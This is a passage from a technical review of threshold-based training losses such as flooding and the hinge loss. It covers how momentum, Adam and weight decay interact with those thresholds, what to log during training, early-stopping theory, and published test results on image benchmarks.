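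Ushio and colleagues correct such distortions with isotonic calibration, which uses one ordinary label per example. It sorts the examples by soft label and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the ordinary labels. The soft labels must rank the examples correctly, but their values can be wrong. Ushio and colleagues also show that calibrated soft labels can still give the wrong Bayes error. If two equally common classes are perfectly separable, a soft label of 0.5 for every example is perfectly calibrated but gives a Bayes error of 50%, when the true value is zero. Their guarantee covers only two-class problems.

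Estimating the Bayes error without soft labels takes many examples. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compared several estimators on simulated data and found that nearest-neighbour estimators were the most accurate overall. Narrowing the 95% range of the estimate to less than 5 percentage points still took at least 1,000 examples per class. It took 2,500 with only four input features, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values.

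*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested nearest-neighbour estimators of the Bayes error on simulated peer reviews and credit decisions, where the true value is known exactly. Even with 4,000 examples, the estimated range often lay entirely above the true value, especially when the true value was low, and overestimates are more dangerous for flooding than underestimates.

Sugiyama asked in 2024 whether flooding and Bayes-error estimation could be combined to limit overfitting automatically. Given the errors above, a Bayes-error estimate currently seems more useful for choosing which flood levels to search than for setting the level directly.

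### Using an auxiliary model

AdaFlood estimates the difficulty of each example with auxiliary models that have not trained on it. Bae and colleagues show why this matters using simulated data with some wrong labels. A model trained on these data eventually memorised them, so its losses on the wrongly labelled examples fell as low as its losses on the rest. When they instead trained a model on a separate sample from the same source, its losses on most of the wrongly labelled examples stayed high.

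This method reduces the search, but the user still has to choose γ, which controls how far each level depends on the auxiliary model. Bae and colleagues tried 19 values of γ on the image data sets, compared with 28 levels for ordinary flooding. They argue that γ is easier to search because it always lies between 0 and 1. The auxiliary training takes additional time. On CIFAR-10, training ten separate auxiliary networks took three to four times as long as adapting a single one, and the final models were equally good.

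### Signs of a bad threshold

If the flood level is too high, the model starts misclassifying training examples again. Ishida and colleagues found that training accuracy eventually fell as they raised the level, but the levels chosen by validation often still allowed the model to fit every training label. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, so at most about 4% of the examples can be wrong at an average loss of 0.03, and at most about 14% at 0.10.

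Some training error is appropriate when the labels are noisy. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the best possible model disagrees with about 10% of the training set. A training error well above the expected noise is a warning sign. Checking the error for each class is also useful, because flooding can leave some examples underfitted, as Aizawa and colleagues point out.

If the flood level is too low, the loss never falls below it, no step changes direction, and the result is identical to ordinary training. This can happen because training is too short, or because weight decay or another regulariser keeps the loss above the flood level. In either case, a count of the steps meant to increase the loss will be zero.

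For the hinge loss, the signs of a badly set threshold depend on whether the size of the weights is limited. If it is, a threshold that is too high leaves some examples permanently below it, so the loss never reaches zero. In the earlier three-point example, the best normalised margin is 0.707, so weights of length 1 can't give every point a margin of 1. If the size isn't limited, the weights grow until the margins reach the threshold, and the main sign is that training takes longer. A threshold close to zero stops training almost as soon as every example is on the right side, much as in the perceptron.

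With margin-based label smoothing, a limit that is too high has no effect, because the gaps between scores never reach it. In Feasible Learning without slack variables, multipliers that keep growing are a sign that the bound is too strict.

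## Running the training and checking that the push has stopped

A zero gradient stops plain gradient descent immediately, but most training runs also use momentum and weight decay, which both keep changing the weights after the gradient reaches zero.

### Momentum carries the weights past the threshold

With momentum, each update is the new gradient step plus a fixed fraction of the previous update, usually 0.9. When the gradient becomes zero, the next update is 0.9 times the last update before it, the one after that is 0.81 times, and so on. These leftover updates add up to nine times that last update.

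In the one-weight model with the hinge loss and a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent reaches w = 1 after ten steps and stays there. With a momentum of 0.9, the weight passes the threshold on the fifth step, at 1.31, and keeps moving towards 5, because each of the five gradient steps eventually moves it by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Cutting the step size to 0.01 reduces that movement to 0.1 per gradient step, the same as in plain gradient descent, but the weight still ends at 1.8.

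Momentum can also change the final direction. On the three label-signed points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 5), training with the hinge loss, a step size of 0.1 and no momentum gave a normalised margin of 0.673. With a momentum of 0.9, the weights keep moving after the gradient reaches zero and end at (11, 7), where the normalised margin is 0.537. Most of that movement comes from the first gradient, which the distant point (10, 5) dominates. The hinge loss has no further gradients to correct the direction once every point is past the threshold. Under the logistic loss, later gradients do correct it, and *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* (2021) finds that a linear model trained with momentum still approaches the max-margin direction.

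Adam also keeps moving a weight after its gradient vanishes, but usually less far. It divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so under a steady gradient of any size, each update is about α, the step size. The movement after the gradient vanishes totals roughly 9α, or 0.009 at the usual α of 0.001.

A bigger problem arises if an example falls back below the threshold after a long period of zero gradient. By then, Adam's average of squared gradients has decayed, so Adam divides the returning gradient by a very small number. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) gives the largest possible update as α(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), which occurs when the gradient was zero at every earlier step. At the default settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this is 3.2α. Momentum keeps moving the weight on later steps, so a single returning gradient can move it by about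 32α in total, however small that gradient is, as long as it is well above the constant ε in Adam's denominator. The effect is smaller if other examples still produce gradients for the same weight, because they keep the average from decaying.

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces sudden jumps in the training loss to the same decaying average. On the loss θ²/2, plain gradient descent converges at any step size below 2, but Adam's loss fell steadily and then spiked even at much smaller step sizes. The average shrank with the gradient until α divided by the average's square root reached about 38, the point at which the paper's theory predicts instability. Lowering β₂, so that the average follows recent gradients more closely, reduced the spikes. The paper does not study threshold losses, but the gradients of the squared hinge and modified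 Huber losses also shrink towards zero near the threshold, which creates similar conditions.

### Weight decay brings examples back

Weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Once the hinge loss is zero, a linear model's margins all shrink by the same factor until the smallest falls below 1. The gradient from that example then pushes the weights up again.

Suppose the one-weight model starts at w = 5 with a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength λ of 0.1. Decay then multiplies w by 0.99 at each step. After 161 steps, w is just below 1, and the next gradient step raises it by about 0.1. Roughly ten more steps of decay bring it back below the threshold, and the cycle repeats. The weight has settled between about 0.99 and 1.09, but the loss keeps pushing it on about one step in ten.

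Weight decay can be applied by shrinking the weights directly or by adding a penalty on their squared size to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) shows that the two methods are equivalent under plain gradient descent but not under Adam, which rescales the penalty's gradient along with the loss's. Once the loss is flat and its old gradients have faded from Adam's running averages, only the penalty's gradient is left. Adam divides that gradient by its recent size, so every weight moves towards zero by about the learning rate α per step, almost regardless of the penalty strength λ.

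This changes the direction of the weights. Starting from (6, 2), such a penalty moves the weights to about (5, 1) after 1,000 steps at α = 0.001. On the three points above, the normalised margin falls from 0.316 to 0.196, while the hinge loss stays at zero. AdamW, Loshchilov and Hutter's version, shrinks the weights separately from the rescaled gradient, so it would keep their direction and pass through (5, 1.67).

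*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that adding a weight penalty to the loss also differs from decaying the weights directly when gradient descent uses momentum. With a momentum of 0.9, a small penalty accumulates in the updates and shrinks the weights about ten times as fast as direct decay of the same strength per step.

Networks with normalisation layers are another exception. These layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so shrinking the weights just before them leaves the scores unchanged. Weight decay then lowers the margins mainly by shrinking weights in layers that aren't followed by normalisation, such as the output layer.

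### Hinge loss with weight decay is the support vector machine

Under plain gradient descent, training with the hinge loss and weight decay minimises

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where zᵢ is the margin of example i and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This is the objective of the support vector machine. A large λ accepts some margins below 1 in exchange for shorter weights. On separable data, a small enough λ makes the solution exactly the max-margin vector, the shortest one that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

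On the three points, that solution is (1, 1), with margins of 1, 1 and 15. Decay pulls the weights towards zero with a force of λ(1, 1). The first two points are at the corner of the hinge, where any slope from −1 to 0 is allowed, so they can counter decay with forces of λ(1, 0) and λ(0, 1). The forces balance for any λ up to 1, and the third point contributes nothing.

Weight decay can therefore correct a direction that the hinge loss alone would leave unchanged. With a step size of 0.3 and no decay, training stopped after one step at (3.3, 1.8). The table shows gradient flow from that point with λ = 0.1.

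| Time | Weights | Margins below or at 1 | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.3, 1.8) | none | 0.479 |
| 5.9 | (1.83, 1) | second point | 0.479 |
| 9 | (1.34, 1) | second point | 0.598 |
| 12 | (1, 1) | first and second points | 0.707 |

At first both weights shrink in proportion, so the direction stays the same. When the second point reaches its threshold, it holds the second weight at 1 while decay continues to shrink the first. The time needed is log(3.3)/λ, or about 12 here. With λ = 0.001 it would be about 1,200, so weak decay leads to the right direction, but slowly. A short run could end with zero hinge loss and almost no improvement in the margin.

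### What happens as the decay vanishes

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, found a general condition under which a loss with a vanishing penalty leads to the max-margin direction. Let C(z) be a loss that never increases with the margin z, and suppose the data are separable. The condition is that, for some threshold T, which may be infinite, and every fixed ε > 0, the ratio

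C((1 − ε)t) / C(t)

grows without limit as t rises towards T. In other words, falling short by a fixed percentage must eventually cost infinitely more than not falling short. Then, as λ approaches zero, the best weights approach the max-margin direction.

The hinge loss meets this condition with T = 1. For ε = 0.1, its ratio is about 11 at t = 0.99 and 101 at t = 0.999. The squared hinge meets it too. The logistic loss meets it with T infinite, because the ratio grows roughly as e^(εt). The loss 1/z fails it, because the ratio is always 1/(1 − ε). Losses that fail the condition need not lead to the max-margin direction.

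When T is finite, the proof first shows that the smallest margin must approach T. If it stayed below T by some fixed amount, the loss would stay above a positive value, while the penalty on longer weights goes to zero as λ does. If it were above T, scaling the weights down would reduce the penalty and keep the loss at zero. The length of the weights is the smallest margin divided by the normalised margin, so when the smallest margin is T, the shortest weights have the largest normalised margin.

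The two kinds of loss produce final weights that point in the same direction but differ in size. In the one-weight model, the best weight under the logistic loss is 5.2 at λ = 0.001 and 11.4 at λ = 0.000001, and it keeps growing as λ falls. Under the hinge loss, it is 1 at both values of λ. A threshold therefore limits the size of the weights even when the decay is extremely weak.

The theorem describes the exact minimum of each penalised loss, not how long training takes to reach it. Rosset and colleagues also leave open whether the max-margin solution predicts best, and they suspect that a model with more regularisation often does better. In *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine* (2004), Hastie, Rosset and colleagues argue that the choice of penalty can be critical. They give an algorithm that finds the support vector machine solution for every penalty strength,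 using about as much computation as fitting one model.

### Two ways to restart margin growth

Molitor and colleagues reduce the penalty strength λ during training. The threshold λ′, the largest λ that still gives exactly the max-margin vector, is usually unknown and can be very small if the classes are close together. Their method starts with a fairly large λ and works in rounds. Each round takes many small steps at a fixed λ and averages the weights from those steps. The next round starts from that average, with a smaller λ and more steps.

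After k steps, the gap between the normalised margin and its best value provably shrinks almost as fast as k^(−1/6). Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, this bound falls about threefold, while the corresponding 1/log k rate for the logistic loss with fixed steps only halves. If λ′ were known, a bound on the distance to the max-margin vector could shrink as k^(−1/2) instead of roughly k^(−1/6).

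In a test on two-dimensional data whose best weights were (0.5, 0.5), the method approached the best direction much faster than gradient descent on the logistic loss. Multiplying one input by 20 slowed gradient descent considerably but had little effect on the method. The paper describes these experiments as illustrations, not as evidence that the method outperforms existing ones.

Lizama's "complete hinge" instead starts with a threshold of 0 and raises it by a fixed amount whenever every example has reached it. Suppose we train on the three points from weights of (3.3, 1.8), with a step size of 0.3 and an increment of 1. The second point starts pushing again when the threshold reaches 2. The weights move to (3.3, 3.3) and then grow along the best direction without limit.

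For linear models on separable data, he proves that the gap to the best normalised margin shrinks in proportion to n/t after t steps with n examples. The proof assumes that the examples closest to the best boundary span the whole input space, and that the increment is large enough relative to the step size. The gap shrinks much faster than with the logistic loss, but the weights also grow in proportion to t instead of log t. The complete hinge has no final threshold, so it doesn't stop pushing as the ordinary hinge does.

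For neural networks, Lizama added a tolerance so that the threshold can rise before the hinge loss reaches exactly zero. He needed it on CIFAR-10, where it was difficult to train the network to meet the threshold on every image.

| Data and network | Complete hinge | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with normalised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 1.39% | 1.80% | 1.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 convolutional layers | 8.86% | 9.16% | 9.86% |

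These figures are the lowest test errors at any point in training, so all three methods look better than they would if the models had been chosen without the test set. The advantage over the better version of cross-entropy is 11 images out of 10,000 on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10, which is too small to establish a general benefit. On CIFAR-10, the two increments that did best in validation, 100 and 1,000, made the gradients explode, so he used 10. He did not try momentum.

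### Kinks and idle examples

At the corner of the hinge, the gradient jumps instead of shrinking gradually, so with a fixed step size the weights hover near the solution, as in the cycle between 0.99 and 1.09 above. Molitor and colleagues describe the same pattern on a larger scale, where an example crosses back below its threshold and causes a relatively large jump, followed by many small steps of decay. Scaling every step to a fixed length did not speed up their method overall. Shrinking the steps or averaging the weights reduces the hovering, but both slow the final approach to the solution.

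Examples above the threshold also waste computation, because the program must compute their scores even though they contribute nothing to the gradient. If 1% of the training examples are below the threshold, a random batch of 128 contains none of them 28% of the time, and that step only applies momentum and decay. The other batches usually contain only one or two, so the gradient is noisy, and it is also small because most programs divide by the full batch size.

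### Oscillation in flooding

Near the flood level, each plain gradient step changes the loss by roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient, so the loss moves up and down by about that much. Momentum can make the swings far larger.

For the earlier loss x²/2, with a flood level of 0.5, a step size of 0.1, a momentum of 0.9 and a start at x = −2, the loss first drops below the level at step 3. The gradient then reverses, but the accumulated updates carry x onwards, and by step 9 the loss is 0.0006. It then rises past the level and reaches 0.94 at step 18. Without momentum, the loss stays between about 0.4 and 0.6 once it has reached the level. A smaller step size narrows the swings, but with momentum, flooding only pulls the loss towards the level and doesn't keep it from falling below.

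### Flooding a batch and flooding the whole data set

Flooding each batch, as Ishida and colleagues do in practice, is not the same as flooding the whole training set. Split the training set into M batches of equal size with losses J₁ to J_M, whose average is J. The absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values, so

|J − b| = |(1/M) Σₘ (Jₘ − b)| ≤ (1/M) Σₘ |Jₘ − b|.

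Adding b to both sides gives the flooded loss on the left and the average flooded batch loss on the right. The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex function. Training on batches therefore minimises an upper bound on the flooded loss of the whole training set.

The flooded loss on the whole set equals the average of the flooded batch losses as long as every batch loss is on the same side of the flood level b, so the two differ only when training gets close to b. Suppose b is 0.05 and two batches have losses of 0.01 and 0.09. Their average is 0.05, so the flooded loss on the whole set is at its minimum. But both flooded batch losses are 0.09, and training raises the first batch's loss and lowers the second's.

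This effect is larger with smaller batches. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.3, the averages of random batches of 128 have a standard deviation of about 0.027, which puts the bound roughly 0.02 above the flooded loss when J equals b. With batches of 32, the difference doubles. Changing the batch size therefore changes the training objective, so a flood level tuned at one size may not suit another.

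### What theory guarantees near the level

Holland and Nakatani asked whether training on these objectives approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. SoftAD's smooth weights make convergence to such a point easier to prove. If the underlying loss is smooth and its gradients are not too variable, the SoftAD objective is also smooth, and the weighted gradient of a single random example is an unbiased estimate of the objective's gradient. For training with clipped gradients, momentum and steps of fixed length, they prove that, with high probability, the average size of the gradient over T steps is at most proportional to T^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors.

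For flooding, both parts of this argument fail. The objective has a kink at the flood level, and the sign computed from one example's loss gives a biased gradient estimate for the objective based on the average loss. The estimate is unbiased only for the upper bound with a separate threshold for each example. That bound also has kinks, so Holland and Nakatani prove their result for a smoothed version, where the average squared gradient shrinks as T^(−1/2), essentially the same rate. However, the result holds only in expectation, and it requires the loss to be smooth for every possible example, not just on average.

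SoftAD's guarantee is stronger mainly because it applies to the objective that SoftAD uses. The guaranteed convergence is still slow, since reducing the bound tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many steps. A stationary point also doesn't have to be at the chosen loss level. With the loss x²/2 and a level of 0.5, both methods have a zero gradient at x = 0, where the loss is zero. The experiments also used ordinary training with a fixed step size, which the theorems don't cover.

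### What to log

The training loss alone can't show whether the push has stopped. With flooding, it is also easy to log the flooded value |J − b| + b instead of the original loss J. The flooded value never falls below the flood level b, so a reading of 0.09 when b is 0.05 could mean a loss of 0.09 or 0.01. The log should record J, computed over the whole training set with the weights held fixed, because an average of batch losses collected during an epoch mixes losses from different weights.

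The size of the weights also needs careful interpretation. In Holland and Nakatani's experiments, which used no weight decay, it tended to keep growing under ordinary training, flooding, SAM and SoftAD, though least under SoftAD. Their image networks contained normalisation layers, which may explain part of this growth. The gradient for a layer followed by normalisation is at right angles to its weights, so each plain gradient step makes them longer. Weights of length 10 reach a length of 14.1 after 10,000 such steps of length 0.1, even if no margin changes. For such networks, the normalised margin should be calculated as if these layers had a fixed size.

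| Quantity | Reading | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples with zero gradient (hinge losses) | 100%, weights constant | Training has stopped |
| | 100%, weights still changing | Momentum or weight decay is acting alone |
| | Steady below 100%, other margins just under the threshold | The loss and weight decay are in balance |
| | Steady below 100%, some margins far under the threshold | The model can't meet the threshold on those examples, or the decay is too strong |
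| Weight norm | Shrinks by the same factor at every step | Only weight decay is acting |
| | Grows along with the margins | The loss is still pushing, or momentum is carrying the weights on |
| | Grows while the margins stay the same | Normalisation layers are hiding the growth |
| Normalised margin | Rises while the hinge loss is near zero | Weight decay is improving the direction |
| | Constant while the weight norm changes | Only the scale is changing |
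| Sign switches per epoch (flooding) | None | The batch losses have not reached the level |
| | About half the steps | Batch losses are scattered around the level |
| | Nearly every step | Descent and ascent alternate, as in the two-step analysis |
| | A few, with long runs between them | Momentum is carrying the loss far past the level, or the steps are very small |
| Full-data loss (flooding) | Steady near the level | Flooding is holding the loss as intended |
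| | Steady but well above the level | A few high-loss batches are raising the average, or another regulariser is limiting the fit |
| | Large swings | The step size or momentum is too high |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 128 has 391 steps. If the loss scattered randomly around the level, it would switch sides about 195 times per epoch.

You can test a hinge loss directly by copying the model, clearing the optimizer's momentum, turning off weight decay and taking one step on the full training set. If the weights don't move, the loss has stopped pushing. This test doesn't work for flooding, because the gradient is usually still large at the flood level. Better evidence for flooding is that the loss on the full training set stays near the flood level over many epochs while the share of examples below that level stays constant.

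## Measuring the cost at test time

Stopping at a threshold can hurt test performance when the labels are clean, since longer training can keep improving the direction of the weights, as Soudry and colleagues argue. It can help when some labels are wrong, because a model that fits every training label also fits the wrong ones. The effect also depends on whether the user needs probabilities or only the predicted class.

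### Stopping early against training to the limit

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models trained with the logistic loss on noisy labels. The inputs are Gaussian, and an input x has the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x·w\*)), where w\* is a fixed vector of true weights. Even w\* misclassifies a constant share of new examples, but some weights fit every training label because the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples.

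If gradient descent stops at the right moment, the model's expected loss approaches the Bayes risk as the training set grows, and its predicted probabilities approach the true ones. With unlimited training, the weights grow without bound, every predicted probability goes to 0 or 1, and the expected logistic loss becomes infinite. The squared error in the predicted probability is then at least 0.09 for an input whose true probability is 0.7, no matter how many examples the model trained on.

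Shrinking the weights afterwards would make the loss finite but would not correct the wrong predictions. Wu and colleagues study a class of these problems in which only a few dimensions matter. They prove that, with high probability, every linear model that fits all n training labels has an error rate that exceeds the best possible by at least an amount proportional to 1/√(log n). Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand examples to a trillion. If the true weights have finite length, the stopped model's excess error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, halving this upper bound takes sixteen times as many examples.

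The lower bound applies regardless of the loss used to train the model, so it also covers a linear model trained to zero hinge loss. The hinge's flat region keeps the weights from growing indefinitely, but once every training example reaches the threshold, the model has fitted the wrong labels too. Weight decay or flooding can avoid the bound only if it is strong enough to leave some training labels unfitted.

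### The right moment to stop

The stopping rule in this theory is a level of training loss. In the simpler version, training stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of the true weights w\*. The argument rests on an inequality that holds for gradient descent with small enough steps, starting from zero, on any smooth convex loss L:

‖w(t) − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(w(t)) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

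Here w(t) is the weight vector after t steps, η is the step size and u is any fixed weight vector. With u = w\*, the inequality implies that as long as L(w(t)) is at least L(w\*), w(t) is no further from w\* than w\* is from zero. The weights are therefore at most twice as long as the true ones. When training stops, the model fits the training set as well as w\* does and its weights are still moderate in length, so standard results limit how much worse it can do on new data.

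Nobody can apply this rule directly, because it requires the training loss of an unknown model, w\*. Wu and colleagues present their result as a guarantee for a perfectly tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm. With a large training set, the training loss of w\* is close to the Bayes risk, which is also the natural guide for choosing a flood level. The guarantee doesn't carry over to flooding, because it relies on the weights having a small norm when training first reaches the level, and flooding keeps changing the weights after that.

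In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, both the expected loss and the error rate on new data were close to their best values at a suitable stopping time. Both rose once the model had fitted every training label.

Weight decay can play a similar role. Wu and colleagues compare gradient descent stopped after t steps with the exact solution under weight decay of strength 1/(ηt), where η is the step size. The two weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart, and the early-stopped one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the other. These bounds are loose, but they hold for every stopping time and every smooth convex loss.

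*Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) proves a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, where gradient descent trains only the input weights. For any distribution of labels, as the data, network width and training time grow together, a suitably stopped network approaches the lowest possible expected loss and the correct probabilities. The bounds are far from practical. To come within 0.1 of the best loss on noisy data, they require a width of around 100 million units, even when the right stopping point is known.

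Fitting every label can hurt when there is only one input variable, though this doesn't prove that a network must stop early. Suppose a classifier fits every training label and keeps the same prediction between two neighbouring examples with the same label. If 10% of labels flip at random, both neighbours have flipped labels in about 1% of the gaps, and the classifier predicts the wrong class throughout those gaps. This alone adds about 0.8 percentage points to the error rate on new noisy labels. More data doesn't help, because the gaps get shorter but also more numerous. The effect can weaken in higher dimensions, where some rules that fit every label predict better.

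### The case for continuing

This argument for stopping depends on label noise. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier bounds for truly separable classes show no benefit from stopping. They also cite work on high-dimensional problems where the max-margin classifier predicts well despite some noise, and they consider their own results compatible with that work.

Stopping early may also lose less of the improvement in direction than the slow 1/log t rate suggests. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) reports simulations with linear classifiers in which the weights turned most of the way towards the max-margin direction early in training, while their length kept growing. Bao also proved that rough alignment arrives early, using the exponential loss to simplify the analysis, but the proof guarantees much less alignment than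 the simulations show. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the best normalised margin is 0.1, it guarantees a cosine similarity of only about 0.32, where 1 is perfect alignment.

### What the hinge loss hides

The hinge loss has a further cost that appears even with unlimited data. Suppose the label at some input is +1 with probability p. If the model gives that input the score s, the expected hinge loss is

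p max(0, 1 − s) + (1 − p) max(0, 1 + s).

Between s = −1 and s = 1, this equals 1 + (1 − 2p)s, a straight line, so its lowest point is at one end. The best score is 1 whenever p is above one half and −1 whenever it is below, so it indicates which class is likelier but not by how much. Under the logistic loss, the best score is log(p/(1 − p)), so we can calculate p from it.

This matters when some mistakes are worse than others. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a clinic should follow up every patient whose probability of disease is above 1/11, or about 9%. A perfect hinge classifier gives a score of −1 both to a patient with a 20% chance of disease and to one with a 2% chance, although only the first needs a follow-up.

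The squared hinge is also flat beyond a margin of 1, but its best score is 2p − 1, which does reveal p, so the flat region alone doesn't explain why the ordinary hinge's best score doesn't. Unlike the squared hinge, the ordinary hinge gives a sparse solution, meaning that only some of the training examples affect it. Suppose 100 training examples have the same input, and 90 of them have the label +1. At the hinge's best score of 1, the ten examples labelled −1 each push the score down with a force of 1. The other 90 are at the corner of the loss, where each can push up with any force from 0 to 1. Ten of them pushing at full force are enough to balance the ten labelled −1, so 20 examples determine the score and the other 80 have no effect.

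The table compares this with three other losses. One of them is the average of the hinge and the squared hinge.

| Loss | Best score, p = 0.6 | Best score, p = 0.9 | Values of p that the score reveals | Fewest active examples out of 100, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | none | 20 |
| Average of the two | 0.3 | 1 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 60 |
| Squared hinge | 0.2 | 0.8 | all | 100 |
| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.20 | all | 100 |

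Bartlett and Tewari proved in 2007 that this trade-off between sparseness and recoverable probabilities holds generally for kernel classifiers, which are support vector machines and similar methods that compare each new input with stored training examples. With enough data, these classifiers are not sparse where their scores unambiguously reveal the probabilities. Sparseness helps a kernel classifier because it leaves fewer examples to store and compare. A neural network stores no training examples, so it benefits much less from giving up the probabilities.

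A trained model rarely reaches the best score at every input, and its hinge scores still vary with how clear the example is. Practitioners commonly fit a logistic curve on data held back from training to convert these scores into probabilities. This often works reasonably well, but it depends on the model falling short of the hinge loss's ideal solution.

### Hinge against cross-entropy in deep networks

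If only the predicted class matters, hinge-type losses can match cross-entropy. Tang reported in 2013 that replacing cross-entropy with a squared hinge in a network's last layer reduced the error from 0.99% to 0.87% on MNIST and from 14.0% to 11.9% on CIFAR-10. The second gain is substantial, but those networks made more than twice as many errors on CIFAR-10 as the ResNet-18 models trained with cross-entropy in later flooding experiments. Lizama's complete hinge also had slightly lower errors than cross-entropy on both data sets.

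Neither experiment isolates the effect of a fixed, flat threshold, because Tang's loss fades gradually as it nears the threshold and Lizama's threshold keeps rising. Both experiments show that a network can learn well from a loss that ignores examples beyond some margin, but they don't establish that ignoring those examples caused the improvement.

### Flooding on small, noisy data sets

Ishida and colleagues found the clearest benefit from flooding on three synthetic problems with flipped labels: the Gaussian clouds, the spiral, and a problem where the boundary between the classes was a line with a sine-shaped ripple. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 500 units for 500 epochs, using only 100 training examples for the Gaussian and sine problems and 100 per class for the spiral. They compared the model from the last epoch with the one from the epoch with the best validation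 accuracy, which is a form of early stopping. The table gives the average test accuracy over ten trials.

| Data | Labels flipped | Ordinary, last epoch | Flooded, last epoch | Ordinary, early stopping | Flooded, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 1% | 90.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| | 10% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Spiral | 1% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
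| | 10% | 82.4% | 87.6% | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Sine | 1% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| | 10% | 78.5% | 85.8% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

With 10% of labels flipped, flooding adds between 5 and 7 points at the last epoch. Early stopping alone achieves about half of that gain on the Gaussians, 40% on the spiral and three quarters on the sine problem, so much of flooding's apparent benefit comes from avoiding the harm of the last few hundred epochs. Flooding is still ahead by 1.2 to 3.5 points after early stopping. It also removes the need to pick the right epoch, since the flooded model is about as good at the end as at its best.

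### Flooding on standard image sets

The gains are smaller on ordinary images without added noise. Ishida and colleagues used five data sets: MNIST, a similar set of handwritten Japanese characters, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They made 24 comparisons, varying the data set, network, regulariser and use of early stopping. Flooding raised test accuracy in 18 and lowered it in four, and the validation search switched it off in the other two. The median gain was about 0.3 points.

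The largest gain from flooding came on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation (random crops and mirror images) and a decaying step size, where accuracy at the last epoch rose from 88.05% to 89.61%. Early stopping brought the model trained without flooding to only 88.06%, so it doesn't explain the gain. Without augmentation or the decaying step size, flooding lowered accuracy from 75.38% to 75.31%.

Some of the small gains may come from the search itself. Each flooded result came from the best of 11 models, chosen on validation data, while each ordinary result came from a single model. A fairer test would train 11 ordinary models with different random seeds and choose the best in the same way.

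Ishida and colleagues proved that a low enough flood level can improve the estimate of a fixed model's true loss, but their proof offers only limited support for these results. When the training loss is below the flood level, flooding replaces it with its mirror image above that level, which is no further from the true loss. The proof assumes that the model doesn't depend on the training data, whereas every trained model does. It also concerns the accuracy of the loss estimate, not the accuracy of the model's predictions.

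### Other groups' tests of flooding and its variants

Later papers repeated the comparison with their own networks and settings. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and averaged five runs. Bae and colleagues trained the same network with early stopping and averaged three. Aizawa and colleagues also averaged three runs of ResNet-18, on versions of CIFAR-10 whose largest class is 10 or 100 times the size of the smallest. The table gives test accuracy, and the results from Bae and colleagues are those with weight decay. The last column is AdaFlood for Bae and colleagues and class-wise flooding for Aizawa and colleagues.

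| Experiment | Ordinary | Flooding | iFlood | Newer variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie, CIFAR-10 | 94.59% | 94.58% | 94.95% | |
| Xie, CIFAR-100 | 78.24% | 78.63% | 79.06% | |
| Bae, CIFAR-10 | 90.35% | 90.09% | 90.57% | 90.82% |
| Bae, CIFAR-100 | 61.49% | 60.96% | 61.63% | 62.31% |
| Aizawa, CIFAR-10, ratio 10 | 70.95% | 71.09% | 70.79% | 71.52% |
| Aizawa, CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | 52.94% | 52.91% | 52.56% | 53.23% |

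Plain flooding clearly beats ordinary training in only one of the six rows. It does slightly worse in Bae and colleagues' experiments, by 0.26 and 0.53 points. The lowest flood level they tried was 0.01, so their search did not include the option of no flooding.

Each variant does best in the paper that introduced it. iFlood gains 0.36 and 0.82 points in Xie and colleagues' experiments, but only 0.22 and 0.14 in Bae and colleagues', and it loses accuracy on the unbalanced data. AdaFlood's gains of 0.47 and 0.82 points are larger than the variation between its runs, though it also uses an auxiliary model. On SVHN, none of the flooding methods was significantly better than ordinary training.

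Class-wise flooding's gains of 0.57 and 0.29 points are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. At a ratio of 100, accuracy on the rarest class rose from 7.6% to 9.5%. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss raised that accuracy to 19.2%, but lowered the average over all classes to 49.2%. On CIFAR-100 at the same ratio, class-wise flooding improved the average by 0.89 points.

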